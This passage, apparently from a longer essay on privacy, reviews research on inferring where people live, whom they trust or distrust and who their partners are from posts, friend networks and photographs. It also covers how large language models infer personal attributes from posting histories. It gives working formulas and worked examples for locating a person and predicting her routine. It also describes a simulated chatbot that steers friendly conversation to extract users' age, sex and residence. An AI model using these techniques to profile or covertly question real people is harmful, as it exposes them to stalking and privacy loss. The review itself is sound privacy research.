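| Her country | None, unless she lives near a border. |
| Her town or city | Small in a large city. In the countryside, the guess may be the wrong village. |
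| Her home | The guess is useless by itself, because a circle with a radius of 5 km covers 79 square kilometres and can contain thousands of homes. |
| Her workplace | If the area has only one hospital, an observer who thinks she is a nurse can still name it. |
| Where she is now | Too large for someone trying to find her, but small enough to show that she is away on holiday. |
| Her routine | None, if the observer knows which ferry she takes and when. |

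Locations also go out of date at different speeds. A home address may stay correct for years, while a person's current location can change within minutes. A burglar who reads holiday posts needs an exact address but only a rough idea of where the owner is now.

*On the Accuracy of Hyper-local Geotagging of Social Media Content* (2014) treats locating a user and locating a single post as related but distinct problems. Most early research focused on locating users, usually by finding their home city.

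### Words tied to places

People in some places use words that people elsewhere rarely use, such as "howdy" in Texas. Cheng, Caverlee and Lee (2010), in *You Are Where You Tweet*, used this to locate Twitter users from their posts alone. They collected posts by 130,689 people in the United States whose profiles named a city, and calculated what share of each word's uses came from each city. To place a new user, they gave every city i a score:

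score(i) = Σ p(i | w) × p(w).

The sum covers all words w in the user's posts. Here p(i | w) is the share of that word's uses that came from city i, and p(w) is how common the word is overall. The city with the highest score is the predicted location.

This first version placed only 10% of the test users within 100 miles (160 km) of their true location. Most words, such as "peace", occur wherever people live, so they hardly help to tell one city from another. Cheng and colleagues therefore looked for words with a clear centre. They assumed that a word's frequency at a distance d from its centre is

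C × d<sup>−α</sup>,

where C describes how common the word is near the centre and α how quickly its use falls away. "Casino" had its centre in Las Vegas and an α of 1.56, so its frequency falls by about two thirds each time the distance doubles. "Tortilla", with an α of 1.04, spreads more widely. The centres are only approximate, and the one for "redsox", Boston's baseball team, was in the sea about 50 miles east of the city.

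A classifier then used these values to separate local words from the rest. Using only the local words, the method placed 50% of users within 100 miles of their actual location.

Small towns posed another problem. A town may have no recorded use of a local word simply because few of its residents are in the data. *Smoothing* corrects for this by borrowing from the surrounding area:

p<sub>new</sub>(i | w) = λ × p(i | w) + (1 − λ) × p(area | w).

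Suppose nobody in the data from Cliffe has used a certain dialect word, but the value for the area around it is 5%. If λ is 0.8, Cliffe's value rises from 0 to 1%, so a user of the word could still come from there. The best version of smoothing raised the share of users placed within 100 miles only from 50% to 51%, so nearly all of the accuracy came from choosing the right words.

Although the method placed about half the users within 100 miles of their actual location, its average error was still 536 miles, so the errors for the other half must have averaged about 1,000 miles. An observer who checked the method's top five guesses would do better, because at least one of them was within 100 miles for 79% of users.

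Priedhorsky, Culotta and Del Valle (2013), in *Inferring the Origin Locations of Tweets with Quantitative Confidence*, extended this kind of analysis to 13 million posts from around the world in many languages. Place names and languages spoken in a small area were the most useful clues. Their method also estimates its uncertainty, so it can give a region instead of a single point, which is less likely to send anyone to the wrong town.

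These methods learn from word counts, so they miss clues that are rare in their data. A large language model can also use general knowledge. For instance, it might connect a complaint about a "hook turn" with Melbourne's traffic rules.

### Where friends live

A user who never mentions a place may still have friends who do. Backstrom, Sun and Marlow (2010), in *Find Me If You Can*, studied about 3.5 million American Facebook users who had entered a usable home address. They compared the distances between all pairs of these users with the distances between friends, and fitted a formula for the chance that two people who live d miles apart are friends:

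p(d) = 0.0019 × (d + 0.196)<sup>−1.05</sup>.

The chance is about 1 in 6,000 at 10 miles and about 1 in 66,000 at 100 miles, so beyond short distances it is roughly inversely proportional to distance.

The method then works backwards from a user's friends to the user's home. For each possible home x, it calculates how likely the user's actual friendships would be if the user lived there:

L(x) = Π p(distance to each friend) × Π (1 − p(distance to each non-friend)).

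The program guesses the home with the largest L(x). Checking every point on the map would take far too long, but Backstrom and colleagues found that the best point was almost always where one of the friends lived, so the program needs to test only those places.

For users with at least 16 friends whose addresses were known, the friend-based estimate was within 25 miles (40 km) of the true address 67.5% of the time. Commercial software that estimates location from a user's internet address was that accurate for 57.2% of all users in the test. The friend-based method was less accurate for users with few located friends, so Backstrom and colleagues suggest relying on the internet address when a user has fewer than five.

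Jurgens (2013), in *That's What Friends Are For*, used a simpler rule based on the median. If a user's five friends live at 0, 0, 5, 10 and 400 km along a coast road, their median position is 5 km and their mean is 83 km. One distant friend has pulled the mean to a place where none of them lives. On a map, the *geometric median* is the friend's location with the smallest total distance to all the others:

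m = the x in L that minimises Σ distance(x, y) over all y in L,

where L is the list of the friends' locations. In the coast-road example, the total is 410 km from the friend at 5 km and 415 km from the friends at 0 or 10 km.

The two methods can disagree even in this simple case. If we leave out the non-friends, Backstrom and colleagues' formula makes 0 km nearly ten times as likely as 5 km, because it gives a large bonus for living right next to two friends. But the friend at 400 km has little effect on either method's estimate.

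Jurgens linked 47.8 million Twitter users who had mentioned each other, but only about 5% had posted enough GPS coordinates to show where they were usually based. He therefore spread location estimates through the network in rounds, much as Dey and colleagues did with ages. In each round, he assigned users the median location of their friends whose locations were known or already estimated. After four rounds, 45.8 million users had a location.

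To test the estimates, Jurgens withheld a fifth of the known locations at a time and tried to recover them. Half of the estimates were within 10 km of the true location. When he instead assigned each user the most common city name among their friends, half were within 406 km, because that rule favours large cities. The share of users placed within 10 km was 26 percentage points higher for those with 25 friends than for those with one, but it fell again for those with more than 100.

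Jurgens also used locations from Twitter to estimate the locations of users on Foursquare, a site for sharing visits to restaurants and other places. These users had not linked a Twitter account, but some of their Foursquare friends had. Half of the estimates were accurate to within 25 km. A user who hides their location on one site can therefore still be located through friends who use another.

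### What a photograph shows

A *vision-language model* is a program that takes pictures and text and can answer questions about them. It learns from many pictures and texts which visual details tend to occur in which places. In a street photograph, the language on a sign may narrow the location to a few countries, the plants may suggest a climate, and the buildings and road markings may make one region more likely. A readable shop name or an unusual building can narrow the location much further. Earlier programs often divided the world map into cells and chose the cell that best fitted a picture.

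In *GeoAgent*, Mukherjee, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) found that vision-language models often described "tropical vegetation" and "motorcycle traffic" correctly but chose the wrong country. They mistook Thailand for Vietnam 23% of the time.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested six models on 1,200 places in 100 cities, using Google Street View photographs. Each model could look around and move a few steps before guessing the location. Six volunteers with varying experience of location-guessing games played 380 rounds on the same set of places.

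| Who guessed | Median error | Mean error | Right city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 5 km | 1,099 km | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 182 km | 900 km | 35% |
| The volunteers | 996 km | 2,754 km | 7% |

Gemini's median error was only 5 km because it identified the right city in 50.1% of cases, which put the median just inside the good guesses. The median would have been the same however far off the other guesses were. When Gemini was given four still views from one spot and could not explore, it was right about 40% of the time and the median error rose to 118 km. GPT-5 Mini identified the right city less often but had a lower mean error, so it probably made fewer guesses on the wrong continent.

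Expert players are much harder for models to beat. In *GeoGuesser Bench*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on 42 rounds from the world championships of GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where a Street View scene is. They converted average scores into equivalent distances, which give less weight to very large errors than an ordinary mean does. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, had an equivalent error of 207 km, compared with 70 km for the better of the two finalists in each round.

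The players had one minute and an interactive map, while the models had up to 40 steps but no map. Counting only the better of two guesses also makes the humans look more accurate. In a separate test in which models could look around but not move, Claude Opus 4.8 did better, with a score equivalent to an error of about 110 km by the same conversion. This result matters for privacy because a posted photograph also shows only one viewpoint, though usually a narrower one than in this test.

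Many of the lower-ranked models scored poorly because they did not answer. Across all 23 models, 46% of the championship rounds scored zero, mostly because the model declined to guess or ran out of steps. On a second set of 80 places, GPT-5.2 ranked near the bottom, but where it did answer, it scored higher on average than GPT-5.4, which ranked third. A low score in such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot work out where a photograph was taken.

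Mao and colleagues also asked the models to name a country, city or street. The five strongest models identified the country in 82 to 89% of cases but the street in only 27 to 46%. There were only 11 street questions, so each of these models answered three to five of them correctly.

Street View pictures are taken from roads, but people also post photographs of meals, pets and living rooms. Accuracy varies widely with the photographs used. In *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025), four Claude models placed 48 to 60% of the photographs in the GPTGeoChat collection within 1 km of their true location, but fewer than 20% of those in Im2GPS. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test on privacy-sensitive photographs in which OpenAI's o3 was significantly more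 accurate than non-experts.

A caption can reveal as much about location as the picture. In *AI Knows Where You Are*, Wang, Shao and Kim (2025) gave models street views of South Korea with no caption, a harmless caption, or a caption containing revealing details. Accuracy depended more on the type of input than on the model's size or design, and revealing captions increased it substantially. Cropping a street sign out of a photograph may therefore do little to hide the location if the caption mentions the new bakery opposite the station.

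### From coarse cues to a routine

An observer can narrow down a user's location by combining clues from several posts, even if each clue alone fits many places. Suppose saltmarsh_wren's country has 200 coastal towns, and 30 of them have a ferry. Only six of those 30 have a ferry to a town with a hospital, and in only two of those six do people use a dialect word that often appears in her posts.

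The times of her posts can also reveal her routine. If she often complains about the ferry shortly before eight in the morning after a night shift, the observer can guess when she finishes work and which crossing she takes home. The estimate of her home may still be several kilometres out, but a ferry terminal is small, so somebody who knows the crossing can predict where she will be. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities* notes that even limited traces of a person's locations can be enough to reconstruct or predict their movements.

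A single estimated location can hide the fact that someone posts regularly from more than one place. If half of a person's posts come from home and half from an office 30 km away, the median may fall at either place, and the mean falls between them. A method that looks for several clusters can identify both places, and the times of the posts may suggest which is home.

Researchers have begun to test combinations of photographs and posts. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) had GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 examine three photographs from the same social media post and merge the separate findings into one estimate. *What Your Posts Reveal* (2026) proposes a benchmark for what a user's posts reveal when combined.

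Combining cues does not always remove errors, because several cues can be wrong for the same reason. If saltmarsh_wren grew up 300 km from where she lives now, her dialect and her school friends would both suggest her childhood town.

### Where the estimates go wrong

Many profile locations are missing, vague or false. Cheng and colleagues found that only 21% of about a million Twitter profiles named a city. Other profiles had entries such as "Wonderland", and the researchers suspected that some users had listed Iran to show sympathy with protesters there. A false location also affects the estimates for that person's friends, and if the method works in rounds, the effect can spread to friends of those friends.

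In *Geolocation Prediction in Twitter Using Social Networks*, Jurgens, Finnethy and colleagues (2015) retested nine friend-based methods on the same network of 15 million users and measured how much the error grew when starting locations came from profiles instead of GPS. For Jurgens's 2013 method, the median of users' largest errors was 102 km with GPS locations and 257 km with profile locations, even with the best of four lists for matching place names to coordinates.

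The retest results were also worse than those of the original studies in other ways. Three of the nine methods did worse than copying the location of a random friend. Backstrom and colleagues' method had a typical error of 72 km, smaller than that of Jurgens's method, but it produced an estimate for only 22% of users, compared with 66% for Jurgens's. An observer who wants to locate as many people as possible may prefer Jurgens's method despite its larger error.

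Travel and house moves cause different errors. A holiday photograph may correctly show where someone was but reveal nothing about where they live. After a move, old friends and old posts still point to the previous home, perhaps for years. Backstrom and colleagues therefore suggest giving more weight to new friendships. A model can also locate a smaller share of posts as a site's users change. Jurgens and colleagues estimated that this share would halve in about four months for their models, mostly because the models had no data on new users. Accuracy for the users they could still locate fell only slightly.

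Accuracy also varies between countries. Jurgens found that friend-based estimates worked well in Brazil, despite its size, because most of its users in the data lived in São Paulo or Rio de Janeiro. Jurgens and colleagues describe a British test in which a program that always guessed London would have been right for over 28% of the users.

Image models have a similar bias towards well-known places. Wang and colleagues found that guesses about South Korea leaned towards its core cities. When they could explore, five of the six models in *GeoAgent* had larger average errors in developing countries than in developed ones, though the gap was clearly larger than chance for only two. People in less photographed places may be harder to find, but models are also more likely to give a confident but wrong location for them.

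As with other traits, researchers can check guesses about location only for people who have revealed it. In Backstrom and colleagues' study, users who shared their address had a median of 105 friends, compared with 47 for all American users, and people with more friends are usually easier to locate. Cheng and colleagues tested only people who had written at least 1,000 posts and listed exact coordinates. Jurgens and colleagues took GPS locations only from people who mostly stayed in one area, which left out frequent travellers. The accuracy figures for guesses based on words and friends therefore mostly describe people who post a lot, have many friends or rarely travel.

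## Inferring trust, distrust and close relationships

Trust involves two people, unlike attributes such as age and home town. If Ivy publishes a list of the reviewers she trusts and Karl is on it, she reveals something about his reputation as well as her own opinions. Beigi and Liu claim that such relationships are easy to infer. This is fairly accurate for the public ratings most researchers have studied, but there is much less evidence about trust that people keep private.

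Researchers record such relationships as *signed links*, connections marked positive or negative. The links usually have a direction, because Ivy can trust Karl without Karl trusting her. Most of the data come from a few sites where users openly state both positive and negative links. *Predicting Positive and Negative Links in Online Social Networks* (Leskovec, Huttenlocher and Kleinberg, 2010) describes three of these datasets, and *Adversarial Signed Graph Learning with Differential Privacy* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives counts for two more, from Bitcoin trading platforms.

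| Site | Meaning of a positive or negative link | Users | Links | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epinions (product reviews) | Trust or distrust of a reviewer | 119,217 | 841,200 | 85% |
| Slashdot (technology news) | "Friend" or "foe", for people whose comments a user likes or finds uninteresting | 82,144 | 549,202 | 77% |
| Wikipedia | Vote for or against making someone an administrator | 7,118 | 103,747 | 79% |
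| Bitcoin-OTC | One trader's rating of another | 5,881 | 21,434 | 85% |
| Bitcoin-Alpha | One trader's rating of another | 3,783 | 14,081 | 91% |

Because positive links are common, a program that always guesses "trust" is right 77 to 91% of the time. Many researchers therefore also use a balanced sample, with equal numbers of positive and negative links, where that program is right half the time.

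### How trust spreads through a network

*Propagation of Trust and Distrust* (Guha, Kumar and colleagues, 2004) describes four patterns in Epinions data that each suggest Ivy trusts Karl, although she has never said so.

| Pattern | What the observer can see | Matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Direct propagation | Ivy trusts Joe, and Joe trusts Karl. | B |
| Co-citation | Ivy trusts Joe. Max trusts both Joe and Karl. | B<sup>T</sup>B |
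| Transpose trust | Ivy trusts Joe. Karl also trusts Joe, so Joe may trust Karl in return. | B<sup>T</sup> |
| Trust coupling | Ivy trusts Joe. Joe and Karl both trust Nils. | BB<sup>T</sup> |

Here B is a grid of numbers with a 1 wherever one user trusts another, and B<sup>T</sup> is the same grid with every link reversed. The combined matrix is

C = 0.4B + 0.4B<sup>T</sup>B + 0.1B<sup>T</sup> + 0.1BB<sup>T</sup>.

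Each further multiplication by C extends the inference by another step, so an observer can connect people who are several links apart.

In each pattern, Ivy controls only one link, her own trust in Joe. Joe, Karl and Max control the others, and Ivy may never have heard of Max. Guha and colleagues expected direct propagation to work best and were surprised that co-citation did about as well by itself.

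Distrust is harder to propagate than trust. If Ivy distrusts Joe and Joe distrusts Karl, Ivy might like Karl because her enemy dislikes him, or she might think that Joe has poor judgement and that anyone even he distrusts must be worse. Multiplying signs, with trust as +1 and distrust as −1, assumes the first reaction and can produce absurd results. If Ivy trusts Joe, Joe trusts Karl, and Karl distrusts Ivy, the product around the circle is −1, which implies that Ivy distrusts herself. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues write in *A Novel Approach to Propagating Distrust* that finding a model that is both logically consistent and psychologically plausible has proved challenging.

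The most accurate version in Guha and colleagues' tests avoids the problem by passing trust along any number of steps but distrust along only one, at the end of the chain. If Ivy trusts Joe and Joe distrusts Lee, the program predicts that Ivy distrusts Lee too, but it doesn't use Lee's opinions of other people to predict Ivy's.

The researchers tested 81 versions of their method on 3,250 Epinions links, hiding one link at a time and predicting whether it showed trust or distrust. The best version was wrong 6.4% of the time, compared with about 15% for always guessing "trust". On 996 of those links, split evenly between trust and distrust, it was wrong 14.7% of the time. The best version's two error rates imply that it found roughly 73% of the hidden distrust links and that about 83% of its distrust predictions were right.

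Much of that accuracy depended on the ratings users like Ivy had given. The best version turned Karl's score into a yes or no by comparing it with the scores of people Ivy had already marked as trusted or distrusted. Using a single cut-off for everybody raised the error on the balanced sample to 25.3%. An observer would therefore lose important evidence if Ivy had rated nobody.

### Predicting a sign from nearby links

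Leskovec and colleagues treated the problem as one for logistic regression, the classifier introduced earlier for Likes. The program knows that Ivy has rated Karl and has to guess whether the rating is positive. It uses two kinds of evidence:

- Seven numbers describe how many links Ivy gives and Karl receives. They include how many of each are positive and negative, and how many contacts the two share.
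- Sixteen more count the triangles that Ivy and Karl form with their shared contacts. The link between Ivy and a contact can run in either direction and have either sign, and so can the link between the contact and Karl, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 types.

On balanced samples, the program correctly classified 93% of links on Epinions, 94% on Slashdot and 80% on Wikipedia. These figures cover only pairs with at least 25 shared contacts, which provide far more evidence than most pairs, so the improvement over the earlier 14.7% error on Epinions is less impressive than it looks. On the full, unbalanced data, accuracy was 90 to 95%, about 15 percentage points better than always guessing "trust".

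Much of this accuracy comes from how people generally rate and are rated, rather than from anything specific to a pair. On Epinions, the seven counts alone gave an error of 11.5%, compared with 6.6% for all 23 numbers. A rule based only on whether Ivy usually gives positive or negative ratings also did well on two of the three sites. A correct prediction that Ivy distrusts Karl may mainly show that Ivy is a harsh critic or that Karl is unpopular.

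The patterns transfer well between sites. A program trained on Wikipedia votes correctly classified 93% of the Epinions links, almost as many as one trained on Epinions itself. Someone could learn the patterns on one site and apply them to another, provided the second site also shows signed links around the hidden one.

### Balance and status

Two theories from social psychology could explain which triangles occur. In *balance theory*, a friend's friend is a friend, a friend's enemy is an enemy, and an enemy's enemy is a friend. The theory ignores link direction and predicts the sign that gives the triangle an odd number of positive links. In *status theory*, a positive link means the user looks up to someone, and a negative link means the user looks down on them.

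Suppose A trusts B and B trusts C. The theories make opposite predictions about C's view of A. Balance theory multiplies the two positive signs and predicts trust. In status theory, A looks up to B and B looks up to C, so the theory predicts that C will look down on A and distrust them.

Leskovec and colleagues' regression weights show how each triangle changed the odds of a positive link when the other triangle counts stayed the same.

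| Known links | Link to predict | Balance | Status | Epinions | Slashdot | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trusts B, B trusts C | C's view of A | Trust | Distrust | −8% | −8% | −1% |
| A trusts B, B trusts C | A's view of C | Trust | Trust | +63% | +134% | +33% |
| A distrusts B, B distrusts C | A's view of C | Trust | Distrust | −52% | −44% | −54% |

Status theory correctly predicts the direction in the disputed case, but the effect is so small that an observer can infer almost nothing about C's view of A from one such triangle. The same two links are good evidence about A's view of C. In the third row, each triangle roughly halves the odds of trust. An enemy's enemy is usually another enemy on these sites, contrary to what multiplying signs would predict.

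Balance theory makes a prediction for all 16 types of triangle, while status theory does so for only eight. Across the three sites, each theory was wrong about the direction of the effect in 29% of its predictions. Status theory did better on the networks as a whole. Leskovec and colleagues could rank the users of each site so that 79 to 85% of the links fitted the ranking, but they found no sign of the two hostile camps that balance theory predicts.

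### Distrust on sites without a distrust button

*A Survey of Signed Network Mining in Social Media* (2015) notes that many sites, including Twitter and Facebook, do not let users state negative links such as distrust. If an observer could infer distrust on these sites, that would be closer to a real breach of privacy, because no user there has chosen to publish it.

In *Negative Link Prediction in Social Media*, Tang, Chang and colleagues (2014) tried to predict negative links using only positive links and people's reactions to each other's posts. They used data from Epinions and Slashdot, hiding all the negative links from the program and using them to check its predictions. On Epinions, a low helpfulness rating for a review counted as a negative reaction. On Slashdot, they used a list of positive and negative words to determine whether a comment was hostile.

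Their method has four steps:

1. The program treats every pair in which one user reacted negatively to the other's posts as a possible case of distrust.
2. It removes the pairs that conflict with status theory, given the positive links around them, and adds some that fit.
3. It trains a classifier on these pairs and on random others, giving more weight to pairs with many negative reactions.
4. If Ivy and Joe are friends and neither has a positive link to Karl, it pushes its predictions about their views of him towards the same answer.

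Because of the last step, Joe's hostile comments can affect what the program predicts about Ivy, even if she has never reacted to anything Karl wrote.

This is much harder than guessing the sign of a known link. On Epinions, only about one in 4,100 pairs had a distrust link, so nearly every pair the program considers is one it could wrongly label as distrust. The recall figures below are calculated from the precision and F1 scores that Tang and colleagues report (F1 combines precision and recall).

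| Method | Precision, Epinions | Recall, Epinions | Precision, Slashdot | Recall, Slashdot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every pair with a negative reaction | 21% | 43% | 15% | 30% |
| Full method | 29% | 37% | 21% | 28% |

On Epinions, the full method's precision is more than 1,000 times the base rate, but about seven in ten of the pairs it flagged had no distrust link. Most of the evidence came from the first step, which was to note who had marked down whose reviews. Someone who used only that step would do nearly as well as the full method and would find more of the distrust links.

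Some of the predictions counted as mistakes may be correct. Ivy may distrust Karl but never have pressed the button, and the test would then count a correct guess about her opinion as an error. The data cannot show how often this happened. It is just as plausible that she does not distrust him, because a low rating may mean only that a review was badly written.

Beigi, Tang and colleagues (2016), in *Exploiting Emotional Information for Trust/Distrust Prediction*, proposed using the emotions people express towards each other as further evidence. Beigi, Tang and Liu (2020), in *Social Science Guided Feature Engineering*, described one way to measure these emotions, which counts high helpfulness ratings as positive emotion and low ones as negative. "Emotion" seems too strong a word for a rating of how helpful a product review is.

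For each user who had expressed negative emotion towards someone, they also randomly picked a person towards whom the user had expressed none. Users were more likely to have a distrust link to the first person than to the second, and chance could hardly explain the difference (the p-value on Epinions was below 10<sup>−47</sup>). But in a sample this large, even a weak association can produce a p-value that small, so it shows only that a difference exists.

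Beigi and colleagues also inferred users' optimism and pessimism from their product ratings. They measured optimism as the share of high ratings among those a user gave to generally disliked products, and pessimism by the low ratings a user gave to products that most people liked. Optimists created more trust links, and pessimists more distrust links. Users also tended to trust and distrust the same people as their friends did. According to Beigi and colleagues, these clues help when a site has few signed links to learn from. A person's product reviews may thus help predict whom they distrust.

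### From public ratings to private trust

Nearly all these studies predict links that users had published and researchers then hid. As with other traits, the results are therefore weaker evidence about what people conceal.

Trust on Epinions is trust in someone's reviews, and a Slashdot "foe" may just be a dull commenter, so none of these links records whether Ivy would lend Karl money or tell him a secret. Epinions paid reviewers according to how often people read their reviews, and Guha and colleagues say that the site introduced distrust partly because users were trying to game this system. A distrust link could therefore be a complaint about cheating.

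People also behave differently when they have something to hide. Suppose saltmarsh_wren distrusts her ward manager but likes all his posts to stay on good terms. Tang and colleagues' method would find no negative reaction and would count her likes as evidence of trust. The method would probably work better on an open feud, but an observer would have little need for it there.

Despite these limits, I think the studies show that other people's links and reactions can reveal a person's opinions of others on the same site. They establish little about inferring hidden trust between colleagues, relatives or friends, except that such inferences are worth worrying about.

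### Finding a partner in a friend list

People might be more inclined to keep romantic relationships private, and researchers have studied these on a much larger scale. Backstrom and Kleinberg (2013), in *Romantic Partnerships and the Dispersion of Social Ties*, used data on about 1.3 million Facebook users who were at least 20 years old, had 50 to 2,000 friends and had named a partner on their profile. They hid the partner's name and tried to identify the partner among the user's friends, using only the links among those friends.

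The obvious guess is the friend with the most mutual friends, but this often picks a colleague or old classmate, because people in such groups tend to know each other. A partner usually knows people from several parts of someone's life. Backstrom and Kleinberg call this pattern *dispersion*:

disp(u, v) = Σ d(s, t),

where the sum covers every pair s and t of the mutual friends of u and v. The value d(s, t) is 1 if s and t are not friends with each other and have no other friend in common within u's circle, apart from u and v. Otherwise it is 0.

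Suppose Ella and a colleague have ten mutual friends, who all work together and know each other, so their dispersion is 0. Ella and her husband have six mutual friends, two from her work, two from her family and two from her old school. The two people in each group know each other, but only the couple connects the groups. Of the 15 possible pairs of mutual friends, 12 combine people from different groups, so the dispersion is 12. Dividing by the number of mutual friends gives 2 for the husband and 0 for the colleague.

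The best version repeats the calculation, giving more weight to mutual friends who also have high dispersion. The table shows how often each method ranked the partner first.

| Evidence | All users | Married | "In a relationship" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of mutual friends | 25% | 32% | 13% |
| Dispersion | 51% | 61% | 34% |
| Photographs together | 42% | 45% | 35% |
| How often the user viewed the friend's profile | 30% | 21% | 44% |
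| All 120 measures combined | 71% | 72% | 68% |

A random guess would be right at most 2% of the time. When dispersion ranked the wrong person first, that person was often a relative. For married users, the top-ranked friend was the spouse or another family member about 76% of the time. An outsider who can see enough friend lists could calculate dispersion, but only Facebook has records of who viewed whose profile. Facebook could therefore identify partners more accurately than an outsider, especially in relationships less than a year old, for which profile views were the best single clue.

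The results also depend on the program already knowing that each user had a partner. When Backstrom and Kleinberg tried to predict whether a user was single, evidence from the friendship network gave 61.6% accuracy, barely better than the 59.8% from guessing that everyone had a partner. Age, gender, country and time on the site gave 67.9%, and adding the network raised this only to 68.3%. A single person can easily have a sister or close friend with high dispersion.

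Suppose an observer used dispersion to guess the partner of every user on a site where 40% of users were single. If the guesses were correct for 51% of the users with partners, the observer would identify a real partner for only about 30% of all users. The other guesses would name the wrong person or assign a partner to someone who was single.

The risk is more serious for someone whose relationship is already known. Among men "in a relationship" with another man, dispersion identified the partner 45% of the time, compared with 37% for all men "in a relationship". A correct guess about such a partner could also reveal a man's sexual orientation. But everyone in the test had named their partner publicly. Couples who hide their relationship may avoid meeting each other's friends and relatives, and would then have few of the mutual friends that dispersion depends on.

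Users with low dispersion to their partner were also more likely to change their status to single within 60 days. A couple could hide their relationship status and still leave this clue, because dispersion depends on friendships among other people.

### Attacks on models of signed networks

Researchers studying privacy in signed networks have recently also looked at the models that companies might train on such data. These models give each user a vector and place people who trust each other close together. Someone who can query a model may be able to work out which links it was trained on, which is called a *link-stealing attack*. *How Feasible is Augmenting Fake Nodes with Learnable Features as a Counter-strategy* (2025) describes several defences that add noise to achieve differential privacy in ordinary networks.

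Ke and colleagues argue that these defences are poorly suited to signed networks. Some models infer the relationship between distant users by multiplying the signs along the path between them, so one altered sign changes the result. If noise gives each sign a 10% chance of flipping, the result for a four-link path will be wrong about 30% of the time.

Their method adds noise during training instead of changing the links. It learns from positive and negative links separately, and limits the number and length of the paths it follows from each user. With at most three branches at each step and four steps, one person can affect at most 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 training examples. This limit lets the method hide all of a person's links with less noise.

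With an ε of 3, link-stealing attacks on this model had AUCs between 0.54 and 0.57 across five datasets, only slightly better than guessing. Attack results on other models with noise at the same ε varied widely, and one attack reached an AUC of 0.84 on Slashdot. One possible reason is that an attacker can also use patterns in everyone else's links, which differential privacy does not hide.

The protected model still did its intended task well, telling positive from negative links on Bitcoin-Alpha with an AUC of about 0.86 at the same ε. Ke and colleagues reasonably present this as a success, since the model stays useful while hiding which ratings it learned from. But that accuracy is a problem for a trader who has kept quiet about a business partner, because anyone with access to the model could use it to guess what the trader thinks of that partner.

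## Language models that read a whole posting history

Most of the classifiers described so far need a new set of examples for each trait they predict. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) note in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* that every earlier method of inferring traits from text had this limitation. A large language model doesn't need new examples for each trait because it has already learned from vast amounts of text how people write about illness, work and places. An observer can therefore give it someone's posts and ask about any trait.

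The model can also use facts about the world. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains about always getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn", a right turn made from the left-hand lane. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, placed the writer in Melbourne, where such turns are common. The commuter named no city and had no reason to think the comment revealed one.

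An LLM can also consider many posts together, so a single request about saltmarsh_wren could return guesses about her town, job, age and health.

### The first large test

Staab and colleagues sampled 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They read the comments, labelled up to eight attributes for each profile, and rated from 1 to 5 how certain they were of each label and how hard it was to work out. Nine models then read the comments, and each gave its three best guesses for each attribute.

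GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was right for 85.5% of the labels, and one of its three guesses was right for 95.2%. Larger models generally did better. The accuracy of Meta's Llama 2, for example, rose from 51% for the smallest version to 66% for the largest.

| Attribute | GPT-4's first guess right |
|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Location | 86.2% |
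| Age | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income | 62.5% |

The labelling took the researchers about 112 hours, or 13 minutes per profile. They estimate that the models took 1/240 of the time and cost 1/100 as much. At that rate, GPT-4 would process all 520 profiles in about half an hour.

The time saved may matter more than the accuracy. A stalker could always spend an evening reading one person's comments, but few people would have spent 13 minutes on each of 10,000 strangers. Several of the eight attributes are also quasi-identifiers, so the guesses can help identify an account's owner.

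In another experiment, Staab and colleagues simulated a chatbot that made friendly conversation while steering it towards the user's age, sex and place of residence. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, who were instructed to keep these three traits private. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's guesses were right 59% of the time. Real people might reveal more or less than the simulated users did.

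### What the labels measure

None of the 520 users confirmed their traits, so the 85.5% figure measures how often GPT-4's answers matched those of careful readers of the same comments, who may have been wrong. If saltmarsh_wren bought the glucose monitor for her father, a researcher and a model could both infer that she has diabetes, and this kind of test would count the model's answer as correct.

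The labels also leave out most of the traits that the comments did not reveal. Eight attributes for 520 people make 4,160 possible answers, but the researchers scored only the 1,066 of which they were at least "quite certain". GPT-4 got about 911 right, which is 85% of the scored answers but 22% of all 4,160. Its accuracy on the rest is unknown. The comments came only from 381 forums where people were likely to reveal such traits. Someone who picks a Reddit user at random should therefore not expect to learn 85% of that person's attributes.

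The test was harder for the models in one respect, because they saw only the comments, while the researchers could also see which forum each comment came from and use a search engine for the hardest cases. The researchers had needed the name of a forum, such as one about Houston, for 51 labels, but GPT-4 worked out many of these from the text alone.

Some of the answers required little or no inference. About 26% of the labels had the lowest difficulty rating, which usually meant that the user had more or less stated the trait, for example by writing "I'm 34" in an old comment.

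But most of GPT-4's success did not come from stated traits. In a comparison covering location, age, occupation, place of birth and income, it was right for 85% of the labels at difficulty level 1, 78% at each of levels 2 and 3, and 84% at level 4. At level 4 the researchers often had to look something up, such as a local drink, and a model whose training data covered the drink has less trouble. Accuracy fell to 69% at level 5, though the whole dataset had only 23 labels at that level.

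### Other ways to get the right answers

Researchers can search for users who state their own traits instead of relying on annotators' guesses. *SPARC* (2026) describes RedDust, a dataset of more than 300,000 Reddit users labeled this way with traits such as profession, age and family status. As in the studies of likes and friends, the labels cover only people who were willing to state the trait.

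Another solution is to invent the users. Staab and colleagues decided not to publish their Reddit data because it was too personal, so Yukhymenko and colleagues built a substitute, SynthPAI. They gave 300 invented profiles to LLMs, which wrote 7,823 comments to each other in character. In a test, people could barely tell these comments from real ones. GPT-4 suggested which traits each comment revealed, and the researchers checked and corrected its suggestions.

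The researchers then kept only the labels that matched the invented profiles, 1,110 of a possible 2,400. This makes every label true but also makes the test easier. Suppose an invented woman of 60 writes like a student, and both GPT-4 and the human checker take her for 22. The filter deletes that label, so a model that makes the same mistake is not penalized. Real accounts contain misleading evidence like this, so a test of inference should include it.

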